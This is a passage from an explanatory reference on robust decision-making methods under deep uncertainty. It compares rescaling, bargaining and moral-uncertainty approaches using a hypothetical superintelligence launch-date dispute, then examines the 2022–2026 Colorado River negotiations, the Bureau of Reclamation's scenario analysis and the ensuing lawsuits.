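In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (2012), Hall, Lempert and colleagues applied both methods to the same choice among greenhouse gas emissions paths. According to Sniedovich's review of a draft, the study compared four strategies across 2,662 combinations of four uncertain quantities, using a version of DICE-07, a model of the climate and the economy. In this version, a major Atlantic ocean circulation could collapse if carbon dioxide passed an unknown threshold, and the strategies could change as people learned more about the threshold.

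The methods led to "similar but not identical" recommendations. Hall and colleagues found that the methods differ in the order of their steps, how they treat gains and losses, and how they use imprecise information about probabilities. The agreement is reassuring but fairly weak evidence, since two methods that choose among only four strategies will often favour similar ones. The study included researchers who had developed or promoted each method, which probably made the comparison fair but also gave them reason to find a role for both.

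Sniedovich's more practical complaint was that the analysts did not need to search outwards from an estimate. Four strategies and 2,662 combinations give only 10,648 results, so they could have examined every one and counted how often each strategy succeeded over the whole range. Sniedovich also asked for the performance figures and learned that a separate computer program had generated them, so outsiders could not check the robustness results from the draft.

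The draft said that neither method strictly ranks the options and that both summarise trade-offs for people to judge. Sniedovich pointed out that Ben-Haim, in his books, tells readers to choose the most robust option. The draft's more modest use is easier to defend, because a robustness curve can inform a negotiation even if nobody treats its highest point as the answer.

In the launch example, testing 100 futures mapped the conditions that rule out an 80 percent compromise. An info-gap analysis around one estimate would have missed many of those conditions, but it gives people who already have a date in mind a figure to monitor. If the official and the donor settle on a 14.7-year delay and research turns out to reduce launch risk by only 3 percent a year, they know that the date no longer meets both their requirements. No other date would either, so they would have to lower a requirement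 or speed up the research.

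## What "acceptable" can mean when values differ

Each method so far takes an acceptability threshold from the teacher, the official and the donor, then searches for a policy that meets all three. In the RDM and scenario discovery examples, the threshold was usually 80 percent of each person's own best result. Using the same percentage for everyone already involves a judgement about how one person's loss compares with another's.

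### A shortfall of 16 percent

In the base future, the 9.5-year delay leaves both the teacher and the donor about 16 percent short of their best results. The teacher's shortfall is 119 years of expected life, and the donor's is 15 percentage points in the chance that humanity has any future. The two are equal only because the analyst divided each shortfall by that person's best result.

It is hard to avoid comparing one person's gain with another's loss. *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) uses the example of Caesar and Bibulus, who shared the consulship of Rome in 59 BC and disagreed bitterly about policy. Their rankings of the policies alone cannot show whether Caesar would gain more from getting his preferred policy than Bibulus would lose. Economists often get around this by measuring both the gain and the loss in money. In an example from *Rational Bargaining* (2026),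 one person values an item at $100 and another at $50, so it seems reasonable to give it to the first.

Money is a poor measure of how much the launch date matters to someone. The teacher can offer no more than their savings, however much they care about the date, and the future people the donor cares about cannot offer anything.

### Own best, range and variance

Analysts can instead rescale each person's results. They can express each result as a share of that person's best, or use the range, scoring the person's worst option 0 and best option 100. They can also equalise the variance, so that everyone's scores are equally spread out around their average.

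Suppose the three people have considered delays of 2.3, 5, 9.5, 14.7 and 39 years, and have narrowed the choice to 5 or 14.7 years. The table uses the base future of this reference's illustrative example and gives everyone equal weight. It lists scores for the teacher, the official and the donor, in that order.

| Scale | 5-year delay | Average | 14.7-year delay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of own best, percent | 97 / 96 / 73 | 89 | 65 / 97 / 92 | 85 |
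| Range, 0 to 100 | 96 / 90 / 26 | 71 | 59 / 92 / 77 | 76 |
| Variance, in standard deviations from the person's average | 0.80 / 0.54 / −0.72 | 0.20 | −0.23 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.35 |

The 5-year delay scores highest on the first scale but not on the other two. Even the donor's least favourite delay gives humanity a 60 percent chance, so on the first scale every delay scores at least 63 percent of the donor's best, and the donor's preferences have little effect on the average. The range scale stretches each person's outcomes to run from 0 to 100, which multiplies the donor's differences by 2.7 and the teacher's by only 1.2.

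As with regret, adding a hopeless option changes the order of two serious ones. If the sixth option is never launching, all three rank it last, since the teacher and the official would have only ordinary lifespans and, in Binder's model, something else eventually wipes out humanity. But it becomes the new zero on the range scale, and the 5-year delay now wins by 89 to 84. The delay also wins on variance, by 0.57 to 0.49.

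Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, discuss the same problem using the example of a grant-maker who receives an extra application, clearly worse than the others, to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals. One remedy they consider is to measure the spread only across undominated options. Here that excludes never launching and makes the 14.7-year delay rank first again, though the variance still depends on how many early and late dates are on the list.

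The best-developed case for variance comes from Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They want a scale that gives each view "equal say" and argue that the range fails because it depends only on the extremes. In their example, Sophie could lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. She is 99 percent confident in a utilitarian theory whose possible outcomes run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 percent confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The range scale makes lying under the second theory as wrong as forcing ten billion people to live in agony under the first, which implies that Sophie should let her family die.

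Equalising variance reduces the influence of theories that, like the ban on lying, sort nearly every option into one of two levels. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also prove that it puts every theory at the same straight-line distance from complete indifference. With other measures of distance, the same argument leads to the range or to a third scale. The proof therefore clarifies the choice of scale but does not settle it.

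They would also rather set the scale across all the decisions a person might face, because setting it separately for each decision can lead to choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. For the launch date, this would require knowing how much the date matters to the teacher compared with every other choice in the teacher's life. Gustafsson raises another problem in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, which is that methods that avoid comparing theories directly, including variance, can recommend a series of choices that is worse by every theory's standards than the opposite choices.

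### When the donor refuses to settle for less

None of these scales depends on how many people might live in the future, because rescaling cancels that number out. A donor with the impartial stance may object to this and ask to count everything in years of life.

In the base future, if launch comes after 39 years instead of 9.5, people now alive lose an average of 351 expected years each, or 2.8 trillion in total, but humanity's chance of survival rises by 15 percentage points. The longer delay yields more expected years of life overall if future people would live more than about 18 trillion years in total should humanity survive. Eight billion people live that many years in 23 centuries. If humanity could last a million years at its present size, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would add more expected years than everyone alive today has combined. A donor who reasons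 this way has no moral reason to accept a bar below the best possible result.

One reply is that the value of extra lives levels off. In Sophie's utilitarian theory, happy lives beyond ten billion add no value. Even if each of those ten billion lives lasted 1,400 years, they would total only 14 trillion years, so the 9.5-year delay would win. But the limit has to be about this low to make a difference, and the donor can fairly ask why one more happy life beyond it should count for nothing.

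Another reply appeals to equal say, which stops a view from gaining influence just by declaring its stakes enormous. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the objection that people can be treated unfairly but theories cannot, so a theory with higher stakes should simply count for more. The objection is weaker when the views belong to different people, who have a claim to fair treatment. Still, equal say only limits the donor's influence and gives the donor no reason to think the outcome is good enough.

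A third reply is that a deal can be better than no agreement even by the donor's own values. Suppose that without a deal, the three people would draw lots and the winner would choose the date. Humanity's chance of survival would then be 78 percent, the average of 60, 80 and 95 percent. The 9.5-year delay gives it 80 percent, so a donor who cares only about survival should still take the deal. The teacher and the official also do better than they would by drawing lots, and all three would do so with any delay between about 9 and 14 years. A donor can therefore reject every standard of "acceptable" below the best outcome and still have good reason to compromise.

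### Bargaining from the no-agreement point

The mathematician John Nash turned this idea into a rule in 1950. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the parties choose the policy *j* that maximises

∏ᵢ (*uᵢ*(*j*) − *dᵢ*),

where *uᵢ*(*j*) is what person *i* gets from the policy, *dᵢ* is what they get if there is no agreement, and nobody may end up worse off than without one. In the base future, the chosen date depends heavily on *d*:

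| If the three fail to agree | Delay under the Nash solution |
|---|---|
| Someone launches at once | 3.6 years |
| They draw lots for who chooses the date | 11.2 years |
| Nobody ever launches | 7.6 years |
| A 39-year ban stays in force | 39 years |

An immediate launch would give the teacher 700 expected years, close to the best possible 726, so the teacher can threaten to reject any delay of more than about five years. If a 39-year ban is in force instead, the donor already has their ideal date and will not give it up. The rule helps people divide the gains from an agreement, but it does not correct imbalances in their bargaining power.

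It also avoids comparing one person's gains with another's. If the donor's stakes were a trillion times larger, every product would be a trillion times larger and the date would stay the same. That answers the donor who wants to count trillions of future lives, but it has a drawback. *Rational Bargaining* points out that a rule with this property must treat the people who value an item at $100 and $50 as if both valued it at $50.

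Nash's rule is one of several options. *Beyond Predictions* (2025), a framework for decisions with multiple stakeholders, also lists maximising the lowest score, the rule that produced the 9.4-year compromise in the scenario discovery example.

### The case for good enough

Asking whose bar to use assumes that people should aim for a bar at all. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines "robust satisficing", the rule that people should choose whatever is good enough across the widest range of possibilities. The paper covers only uncertainty about facts, not disagreements about values.

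Like Lempert and colleagues, they distrust policies tuned to a single best guess, but they also criticize the standard cautious rules. Some of these rules use only the most pessimistic estimate, and others use only the most pessimistic and the most optimistic. Robust satisficing takes into account how many estimates support a policy.

However, ranking policies by the number of futures in which they pass gives the same result as assuming that every future is equally likely and that the only goal is to pass. The operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged such an equivalence for their own robustness measure in 1972. People who chose the method because they couldn't agree on probabilities may therefore end up using equal ones without noticing.

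Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply for analysts who count probability estimates instead of futures. If the evidence is too vague to single out any estimate as correct, then counting estimates does not imply how likely each is to be correct. They are unsure how persuasive this is, since RDM researchers often call the probabilities "unknown", as if there were a correct answer to find. Analysts who count futures cannot use this reply, because exactly one future will happen. This seems right, and it applies to the 100 launch futures, where evenly spaced values of launch risk and safety progress took the place of a judgement about which values were likely.

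They also ask why people should count the cases in which a policy is good enough rather than those in which it is best. Herbert Simon defended satisficing because looking for the best option takes effort. That reason doesn't apply here, because the analyst has already laid out the options side by side.

Mogensen and Thorstad look to voting theory instead, treating each probability estimate as a voter. Counting the cases in which a policy is best resembles plurality voting, where people vote for one favourite, while counting the cases in which it is good enough resembles approval voting, where they can vote for every option they find acceptable. Suppose 60 percent of voters want a carbon tax with subsidies and 40 percent want only the tax. If the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split 30–30, and the tax-only policy wins. Under approval voting, they can support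 both versions. This matters for policy because analysts can always divide an option into variants, such as launching in 9 years or in 9.1.

The defence works only if the bar is fixed. RDM analysts often define "good enough" by regret, which depends on the other options available. A bar of 80 percent of one's own best has the same defect. Suppose a new research programme could make launch risk fall by 20 percent a year instead of 10. The teacher's best possible life expectancy would rise from 726 years to about 840. The original 9.5-year plan would still give the teacher 607 years, but it would now fall below the bar because 607 is less than 73 percent of the new best.

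Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute bar, especially for catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. For the same reason, absolute bars for the launch date, such as 600 expected years or an 80 percent chance of survival, seem better than a common percentage, though they look less even-handed.

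Mogensen and Thorstad don't consider the case for satisficing settled. They think the strongest obstacle to their defence is that, although approval voting may be better than plurality voting, another method that needs no bar may be better than both.

When the voters are people with different values rather than probability estimates, they can exaggerate what they need. If the donor claims to need 85 percent instead of 80, the range of delays that both the donor and the teacher accept shrinks from almost three years to less than five months. Counting approvals also lets two people outvote a third. In the opening example, launching in ten years is acceptable to the teacher and the official in both futures, so it gets four approvals out of six no matter how far it falls short for the donor.

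### One official who cannot decide

Most of the rival methods come from work on moral uncertainty, which concerns one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The official, for example, might doubt that humanity's welfare is the right standard and give some credence to each of the three stances.

The most widely defended approach is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The official scores how strongly each stance supports a date, multiplies the scores by the credence in each stance, adds up the products and picks the date with the highest total:

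Σᵢ *pᵢ* × choiceworthinessᵢ(*j*).

Its main strength is that it treats moral doubt like any other doubt. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that eating meat is fine and a 40 percent chance that it is as bad as cannibalism, and who only slightly prefers the taste of meat. It seems sensible for this person to order something vegetarian, even though they think meat is probably fine. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) favours a different method but acknowledges that the need to avoid circular and self-defeating series of choices pushes people towards this one.

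But the official needs a common scale, and a scale that counts future lives can lead to fanaticism, where an unlikely theory with enormous stakes determines the choice. If humanity could last a million years at its present size and the official counts years of life, a credence of 0.3 percent in the donor's stance is enough to make the 39-year delay better than the 9.5-year one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether fanaticism is a flaw, since an unlikely disaster can be worth a lot of effort to prevent.

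Bostrom (2009) proposed a moral parliament as an alternative, calling it "a kind of metaphor". In the version that Newberry and Ord prefer, each theory gets delegates in proportion to the official's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions to a small minority. The option with the most votes actually wins, so the official doesn't risk drawing an extreme date that few delegates support.

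With equal credence in each stance, this case is much like the earlier example of drawing lots, so the delegates should settle on a delay between about 9 and 14 years. The strongest argument for the parliament is that it finds such compromises without a common scale, and that exaggerated stakes give a theory no extra power. When every middle option somewhat disappoints both sides, maximising expected choiceworthiness tends to pick an extreme, while delegates can still agree on a middle option.

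The parliament's main weakness is that majority preferences can form a cycle. If three equal groups of delegates rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Deciding many issues together reduces such problems, because delegates can concede one issue to win another. But the official would then have to imagine negotiations over a lifetime of choices.

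Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the imagined debate with Nash's formula, raising each theory's gain to the power of the person's credence in it. This makes the idea precise enough to test, and they find two main faults. First, people torn between a poverty charity and an animal charity often want to split their money. The formula can support this, but it rates a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum just as highly, which few of them would accept. Second, its recommendations can change depending on whether someone takes two decisions separately or together. They tentatively conclude that at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness is better, though they think someone worried about fanaticism could reasonably disagree.

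Splitting is easier when the decision involves a budget. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a donor torn between global health and the long-term future. One plausible answer is to give 60 percent of the money to health charities. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) explores a form of internal bargaining in which each theory receives resources in proportion to the person's credence in it. The official could divide a research budget this way but has to choose a single launch date.

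### Three people who disagree

The teacher has grounds for complaint if the others choose a date that will probably come too late. When the official settles an inner conflict badly, there is no such person behind the rejected theory. Consent therefore matters between people in a way that it doesn't between theories, and a rule that suits one undecided official may be wrong for a government.

The no-agreement point also changes. Philosophers who apply bargaining to a single mind have to invent one, but between people it depends on who can launch and who can stop a launch. If all eight billion people had a veto, which may sound like the fairest way to secure consent, there would probably never be a launch. That would suit people who dislike superintelligence altogether, but the teacher would lose any hope of living beyond an ordinary lifespan.

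People can also make side payments, which could be cheap here. If better heart treatment raised the teacher's remaining life expectancy without superintelligence from 15 years to 21, a launch after 9.5 years would be as good for the teacher as a launch on the ideal date would be without the treatment. The donor could pay for the treatment in return for the longer wait. But both would have to keep to the deal for years, and partners in a joint plan may defect when they can do better alone, as planners have found with regional water utilities.

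RDM largely lets the decision makers choose how high to set each bar, which is reasonable for a single water agency but gives rivals a reason to exaggerate. Echenique and Núñez offer a procedure for two parties in which neither has to state a bar. One party proposes a set of policies. The other either picks a policy from it or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first party must then pick.

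Suppose the teacher and the donor apply this to all delays from 2.3 to 39 years. If the teacher offers only early dates, the donor can reply with an equally long stretch of late ones. The teacher therefore does best by offering every delay up to the midpoint, about 20.7 years, which the donor then picks. Nobody has to know what either of them wants, because the other party can answer a small, selfish offer with an equally small one.

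However, the result depends on how they measure the size of a set. If they measure it in percentage points of launch risk instead of years, the midpoint is a delay of 9.0 years. The teacher would live an expected 619 years if they used percentage points and 342 if they used years, so the two sides would have good reason to argue about the unit before they started.

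## The Colorado River: a large test among rival states

The teacher, the official and the donor are invented, but the governments that share the Colorado River are real and can walk out of a negotiation or go to court. The river supplies water to about 40 million people and 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states and Mexico. Between 2022 and 2026, the US government tried to get the states to agree on new rules for the river's two largest reservoirs. It used robustness tests and scenario discovery to compare the options. The states did not agree, and two of them are now fighting the government's own plan in court.

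The Colorado River Compact of 1922 divides the river between two groups of states. It gives 7.5 million acre-feet (maf) a year to the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same to the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). One acre-foot typically supplies three Arizona homes for a year, according to Casanova (2026) in *Arizona joins Nevada to fight federal Colorado River plan*.

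The 1922 shares were based on an estimated flow of about 18 million acre-feet (maf) a year. From 2000 to 2024 the flow averaged only 12.9 maf, according to the Department of the Interior's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* (2026). Between 2020 and 2024, the Upper Basin used 3.8 maf a year and the Lower Basin used 6.5 maf. Evaporation and Mexico's use brought the total to 13.1 maf, slightly more than the 2000–2024 average flow.

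The states all want water and disagree mainly about who should use less of it, so the case tests the methods on rival interests more than on rival values. Dividing water should also be easier than choosing a launch date, because the states can split it in any proportion.

### From a planning study to a decision

The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams, began investing heavily in better flow forecasts in 2004. According to its *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), the forecasts improved only a little, and long-range projections still differ on how dry the river will become. In 2012 the bureau worked with RAND on the Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study, which introduced methods for deep uncertainty into its long-term planning. In RAND's report, *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (2013), Groves, Fischbach and colleagues looked for robust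 strategies that would make water deliveries more reliable. This was a planning exercise and did not oblige any state to give up water.

The new rules would replace guidelines adopted in 2007, which expire in 2026. Those guidelines determine how much water the Colorado River's dams release and how much less the Lower Basin receives in a drought. In earlier planning, the Bureau of Reclamation relied on risk percentages, such as the share of simulated river flows in which a reservoir drops below a critical level.

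In *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), the Bureau of Reclamation explains why it stopped relying on risk percentages. (DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty.) These percentages can vary greatly depending on whether an analyst simulates flows like those of the past 30 years or flows that keep declining, and scientists don't agree on how likely each is. The bureau now believes its older projections failed to convey the real danger and contributed to leaving the reservoirs with too little protection.

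### 1,200 futures and 791 users

In January 2026, the bureau published a draft study comparing several alternatives, each a set of rules for Lake Powell, the upper reservoir, and Lake Mead, the lower one. It tested each alternative in 1,200 futures running from 2027 to 2060, combining 400 sequences of river flows with three starting levels of storage. Some sequences were drier than anything on record. The bureau chose the sequences for variety, so the share of futures in which something happens is not its probability.

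A river model calculated reservoir levels and water deliveries in each future. Other models worked out the effects on electricity, water temperature, dust and smallmouth bass, among other things. The draft contained more than 100 analyses of robustness and vulnerability for 17 resources.

The bureau needed to define acceptable performance for each resource. Specialists, many from federal agencies and consulting firms, met three to six times per resource to set a goal. A typical goal was for Lake Powell to stay above 3,500 feet in every month. The bureau measured robustness as the share of futures that met the goal, partly because experts could fit the goal to each resource, such as fish or power stations. But this meant that specialists, rather than the states that would have to live with the results, set most of the goals.

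In November 2023, the bureau launched an online tool for the public. Users could choose from hundreds of existing operating strategies or design new ones, set their own standards for what they needed from the river, and see where each strategy failed. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 strategies. The bureau also held six training webinars, whose participants included tribes, states, irrigation districts and Mexico.

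### A plan with no margin for drought

One of the draft's alternatives, called Supply Driven, grew out of ideas the bureau explored with the states in 2025. Each year, Lake Powell would release 65 percent of the river's average natural flow over the previous three years. If that average were 12 maf, the release would be 7.8 maf. The rule is appealing because releases fall automatically as the river shrinks.

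To find when it would fail, analysts labelled each of the 1,200 futures by whether Lake Powell always stayed above 3,500 feet. They then applied PRIM, the peeling algorithm from scenario discovery, to 15 flow statistics, such as the driest single year and the driest ten-year period. To keep the results easy to understand, they tested one statistic at a time, looking for the cut-off at which about 90 percent of the futures predicted to succeed did so. They kept the statistic that best predicted failure across all the alternatives.

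Under the Supply Driven rules, Lake Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the river averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over any ten years. The driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. The bureau concluded that these rules can reasonably be expected to fail unless the future is wetter than the recent past.

A rough calculation suggests why. At a flow of 11.8 maf, releasing 65 percent would leave 4.1 maf above the dam. Upper Basin users have recently taken 3.8 maf, so only 0.3 maf would be left to cover evaporation and refill the reservoir.

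The 3,500-foot level is a buffer above 3,490 feet, below which Glen Canyon Dam cannot generate power and can release water only through outlets that engineers do not trust for long-term use. The two flow figures differ by less than 1 percent, so the plan has almost no margin for another such drought, though the finding doesn't prove that one would push the lake below the buffer.

The final study of July 2026 uses 400 futures per alternative instead of 1,200, and its threshold for Supply Driven is 12.5 maf instead of 11.9. The new threshold applies to the average flow from 2027 to 2036, while the old one applied to the driest ten years at any time before 2060, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the plan got worse. But it makes the plan's weakness easier to see. Nine of the 111 ten-year periods since 1906 were at or below 12.5 maf, and seven of those nine ended in 2000 or later.

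The next table compares the alternatives in the final study. The cuts include assumptions about Mexico. The robustness figures cover 2027 to 2039. The last column gives a threshold for average flow from 2027 to 2036. If the flow is at or below that threshold, Lake Powell would probably drop below 3,500 feet at least once.

| Alternative | Largest yearly cut, maf | Futures in which Powell stays above 3,500 feet | Futures in which Mead stays above 975 feet | Flow threshold for Powell, maf |
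|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% | 19.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 62% | 11.9 |
| Supply Driven, cuts by priority | 2.1 | 35% | 69% | 12.5 |
| Supply Driven, proportional cuts | 2.1 | 35% | 81% | 12.5 |
| Preferred Alternative, as modelled | 3.6 | 58% | 72% | 10.1 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% | 9.3 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 77% | 8.1 |

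Supply Driven keeps Lake Powell above the line in more futures than Basic Coordination does, but it has a worse flow threshold. As with the launch dates, the ranking can depend on the measure, though here the two measures also cover slightly different periods.

The bureau calls its Preferred Alternative "reasonably unlikely" to let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet in the next ten years, because the river has never averaged as little as 10.1 maf over a decade. This argument is weak because the bureau notes in the same study that flows since 2000 have repeatedly been lower than any previously observed, and estimates that the ten years ending in 2026 will set another record low, at about 11.5 maf. The argument also relies on past flows to judge the odds, which the analysis was supposed to avoid.

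### No deal among the seven states

The bureau left a preferred alternative out of the January draft so the states could still agree on one. They still had not agreed when public comments closed in March, when the final study appeared at the end of July, or when the government made its decision on August 21. New operations had to begin on October 1. According to the Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026), the secretary of the interior had called all seven governors together several times, which no other secretary had done in modern history.

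In 2007, the department set rules for about twenty years. Without a deal among the states, it gave up on doing so again and adopted a ten-year framework that sets limits, within which it expects to issue new operating rules every two years. Lake Powell may release between 5 and 12 million acre-feet a year. Cuts to the Lower Basin may reach 3 million acre-feet a year, 40 percent of that basin's share under the Compact. If the states reach an agreement later, the department will give it priority when writing the next set of rules.

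The framework is only partly an adaptive policy. If forecasts put Lake Powell below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000, the department will consult the states about further action, but the framework doesn't specify that action. The rules for 2027 and 2028 are more precise about releases. The bureau will adjust releases until April to try to keep Lake Powell at or above 3,510 feet.

The same rules reduce deliveries to the Lower Basin by 1.25 million acre-feet in each of the two years. If the three states carry out a sharing agreement they have proposed, Arizona will lose 760,000 acre-feet a year, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). These cuts equal 27 percent of Arizona's legal share, 10 percent of California's and 17 percent of Nevada's. The Upper Basin faces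 no mandatory cuts.

### The case in court

Nevada sued on August 24, three days after the decision. Heath (2026), in *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation*, reports that the decision could cut the state's 300,000 acre-feet a year by up to 213,556. Snider (2026), in *Nevada launches legal war over Trump's Colorado River plan*, notes that the governor, a Republican, was facing a tight race for re-election. The lawsuit may therefore also have had political advantages.

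Arizona asked to join the case on October 16. Its water director said the state had left more than 5.5 maf in Lake Mead since 2014 and that the plan put "the entire burden of sacrifice" on three states. In late October the Central Arizona Project, which supplies river water to the most populated parts of Arizona, also asked to join. Edwards reports in *Colorado River water fight escalates as Arizona heavyweight to join Trump lawsuit* (2026) that the project argues the plan allows a continuing breach of the Compact. The decision could eventually dry up the project, as Davis reports in *Arizona joins Nevada's lawsuit vs. US over Colorado River cuts* (2026).

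Upper Basin leaders reject the charge of unfairness, saying their states regulate water strictly and already make users take less when the supply is low. The speaker of Utah's House of Representatives accused Nevada of making a difficult situation worse, as Larsen reports in *Utah House speaker criticizes Nevada's Colorado River lawsuit* (2026).

On November 6, Klepp (2026) reported that the federal government had asked for more time to respond to Arizona's lawsuit over the Colorado River. In late October, the Central Arizona Project was still trying to complete an agreement with California and Nevada that would last through 2028. As of December 2026, the Lower Basin is therefore weeks away from cuts under a plan whose legality remains unsettled.

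### What the analysis achieved

The analysis gave the parties and the scientists a common set of futures, so they could compare effects on fish, power and farms without first agreeing on what the weather would be. *Modeled dissolved oxygen and water temperature in the Colorado River* (USGS, 2026), for instance, used the same 1,200 futures per alternative to predict conditions for aquatic life below Glen Canyon Dam.

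However, the methods for deep uncertainty deserve only part of the credit. RiverWare (2026), whose software runs the river model, points out that planners have long relied on both, and that the questions they asked changed. The analysis was also still disputed despite the use of common futures. Law360's *Nevada Challenges Feds' Plan For Colorado River Shortages* reports that Nevada's lawsuit calls the government's review and analysis flawed.

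The analysis was best at exposing weak plans, and anyone who wanted to keep the old rules had to explain why the river would recover. Under current strategies, Lake Powell would probably drop below 3,500 feet if the next ten years were no wetter than the last ten, which averaged 12.1 maf. The No Action alternative would probably fail even in a repeat of the wettest decade on record.

The online tool also helped people develop better plans. It played a major role in shaping the rules for releases and cuts in Maximum Operational Flexibility, which came from a proposal by a group of conservation organisations. The National Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service used the tool with the bureau to set the goals for Lake Powell's operations under Enhanced Coordination. These two alternatives protected Lake Powell better than any others in the study, including the one the bureau eventually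 preferred.

The *Conservation Groups’ Joint Comment Letter* urged the bureau to go further by building a new framework from the elements that had worked in the analysis instead of choosing one of the existing alternatives. This is the revision step of RDM. The bureau added a new alternative in the spring of 2026. In a repeat of the driest decade on record, this alternative protects the reservoirs about as well as the most protective plans while imposing smaller average cuts.

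But the bureau tested assumed rules, because the framework leaves the actual rules to be written every two years. The department then declined to adopt the assumptions about how large the cuts would be and how they would be divided. The 58 percent in the table is therefore the result for one way officials might use the framework, and they could do better or worse.

There is also little evidence that the exercise changed anyone's mind. The bureau counts users and strategies, and assumes that many people learned from the tool, but its figures don't show whether any negotiator made a concession because of the tool. Lempert and colleagues had wanted proof that such exercises bring real opponents closer together. The Colorado River states had a public tool for more than two years and still could not agree.

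### Who should lose water

In the driest futures, no alternative avoids serious harm. When the river averages less than 10 million acre-feet a year, Lake Mead is below 975 feet in 49 to 59 percent of months even under the three most protective alternatives. The bureau acknowledges that very large cuts might not be enough to stabilise the reservoirs. The analysis can still show how losses differ between alternatives, but people have to decide who bears them.

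The bureau's Supply Driven results cover two ways of sharing cuts among Lower Basin users, one based largely on the priority of their legal rights and one more proportional. Lake Mead stayed above 975 feet in 69 percent of futures with the first and 81 percent with the second. The difference came partly from how much conserved water the model assumed users would store in the lake. The higher percentage may be a good reason to prefer proportional cuts if the aim is to protect Lake Mead. But proportional cuts would help a city with weak rights and hurt a farm district with strong ones, and the results can't be used to decide which has the better claim.

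The 1,200 futures covered an enormous range of weather, but the alternatives included few ways to share its effects between the two basins. Cuts to the Lower Basin went as high as 4 maf a year, including the assumed share for Mexico, while Upper Basin users were expected to conserve no more than 0.35 maf under any alternative. The bureau could model the conserved water once it reached Lake Powell, but it left the measures that would produce that water out of the study. Analysts therefore could not find out how a large mandatory cut in the Upper Basin would perform, even though the Lower Basin states went to court over the division between the basins.

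The only partial agreement came from bargaining rather than modeling. In May 2026, the three Lower Basin states proposed how to divide cuts of up to 1.5 maf a year among themselves, and the bureau then put their formula into its model for 2027 and 2028.

### Did the law cause the deadlock?

Perhaps no method could have succeeded, because the law had already given each side a claim to defend. The Compact promises the two basins 15 maf a year, more than the river now carries. Lower Basin states can point to their 7.5 maf, and Upper Basin states can reply that they have never asked for all of theirs and use only about half of it.

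Federal officials also had limited power to impose a compromise. They can reduce deliveries from Lake Mead, but they must divide the reductions as existing law requires unless the holders of water rights agree to something else. They could therefore test a proportional split in the model but could not adopt it without that agreement.

The Compact also forbids the Upper Basin states to cause the flow at Lee Ferry, just below Lake Powell, to drop below 75 maf over any ten consecutive years. The states disagree about what releases from the lake the law requires. In the driest futures, the median ten-year flow at Lee Ferry was 76.0 maf under Basic Coordination, but only 72.4 under Maximum Operational Flexibility and 70.6 under Enhanced Coordination. The two alternatives that were best for Lake Powell were thus the most likely to provoke a legal fight over the Compact. The bureau had no model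 of the courts, so a plan it found robust for the reservoir could still fail in court.

The law also affected what each side could expect without a deal. In the launch example, a donor who already had a 39-year ban would not bargain it away. The Upper Basin's position was similar, because a federal plan would probably cut deliveries from Lake Mead the most, but it was weaker because the Upper Basin still had something to lose. According to the trade magazine ENR, when Lake Powell is low, its power revenue shrinks, and the Upper Basin states bear more of the costs and face a greater risk of missing their Compact obligations.

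However, the law cannot be the whole explanation, because the same Compact was in force when the states and the federal government agreed on drought responses in 2007, 2014 and 2019. Klepp notes in *How Nevada lawsuit could impact Arizona's Colorado River water cuts* (2026) that the states have mostly kept their disputes out of court for a century, apart from *Arizona v. California*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1963.

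The biggest change since then is that there is less water. The winter of 2025–2026 brought the smallest snowpack on record, and by August the two reservoirs together held 12.5 maf, less than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963. The states could share moderate cuts in 2019 and hope for snow, but by 2026 any agreement meant accepting a large and possibly permanent loss, so each side had more reason to insist on its legal rights.

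The choice of method probably made less difference than the law or the drought. The bureau had used RAND's methods since 2012, so the methods were available both when the states reached a deal in 2019 and when they failed to in 2026. The talks might have gone worse without the analysis, or might have succeeded if the bureau had tested mandatory cuts in both basins, but one river and one round of negotiations are too little evidence to settle either point.

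## Regional water, coastal and climate plans

The Colorado River states never agreed on a plan, so their case offers little evidence about what happens after people adopt one. Planners have also used RDM and related methods for city water supplies, a shrinking coastline and global emissions. A plan can do well in thousands of simulated futures and still fail the three tests that matter in each case: whether anyone adopted it, whether it lasted, and whether the people who lost most by it accepted it.

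### Four water utilities in North Carolina

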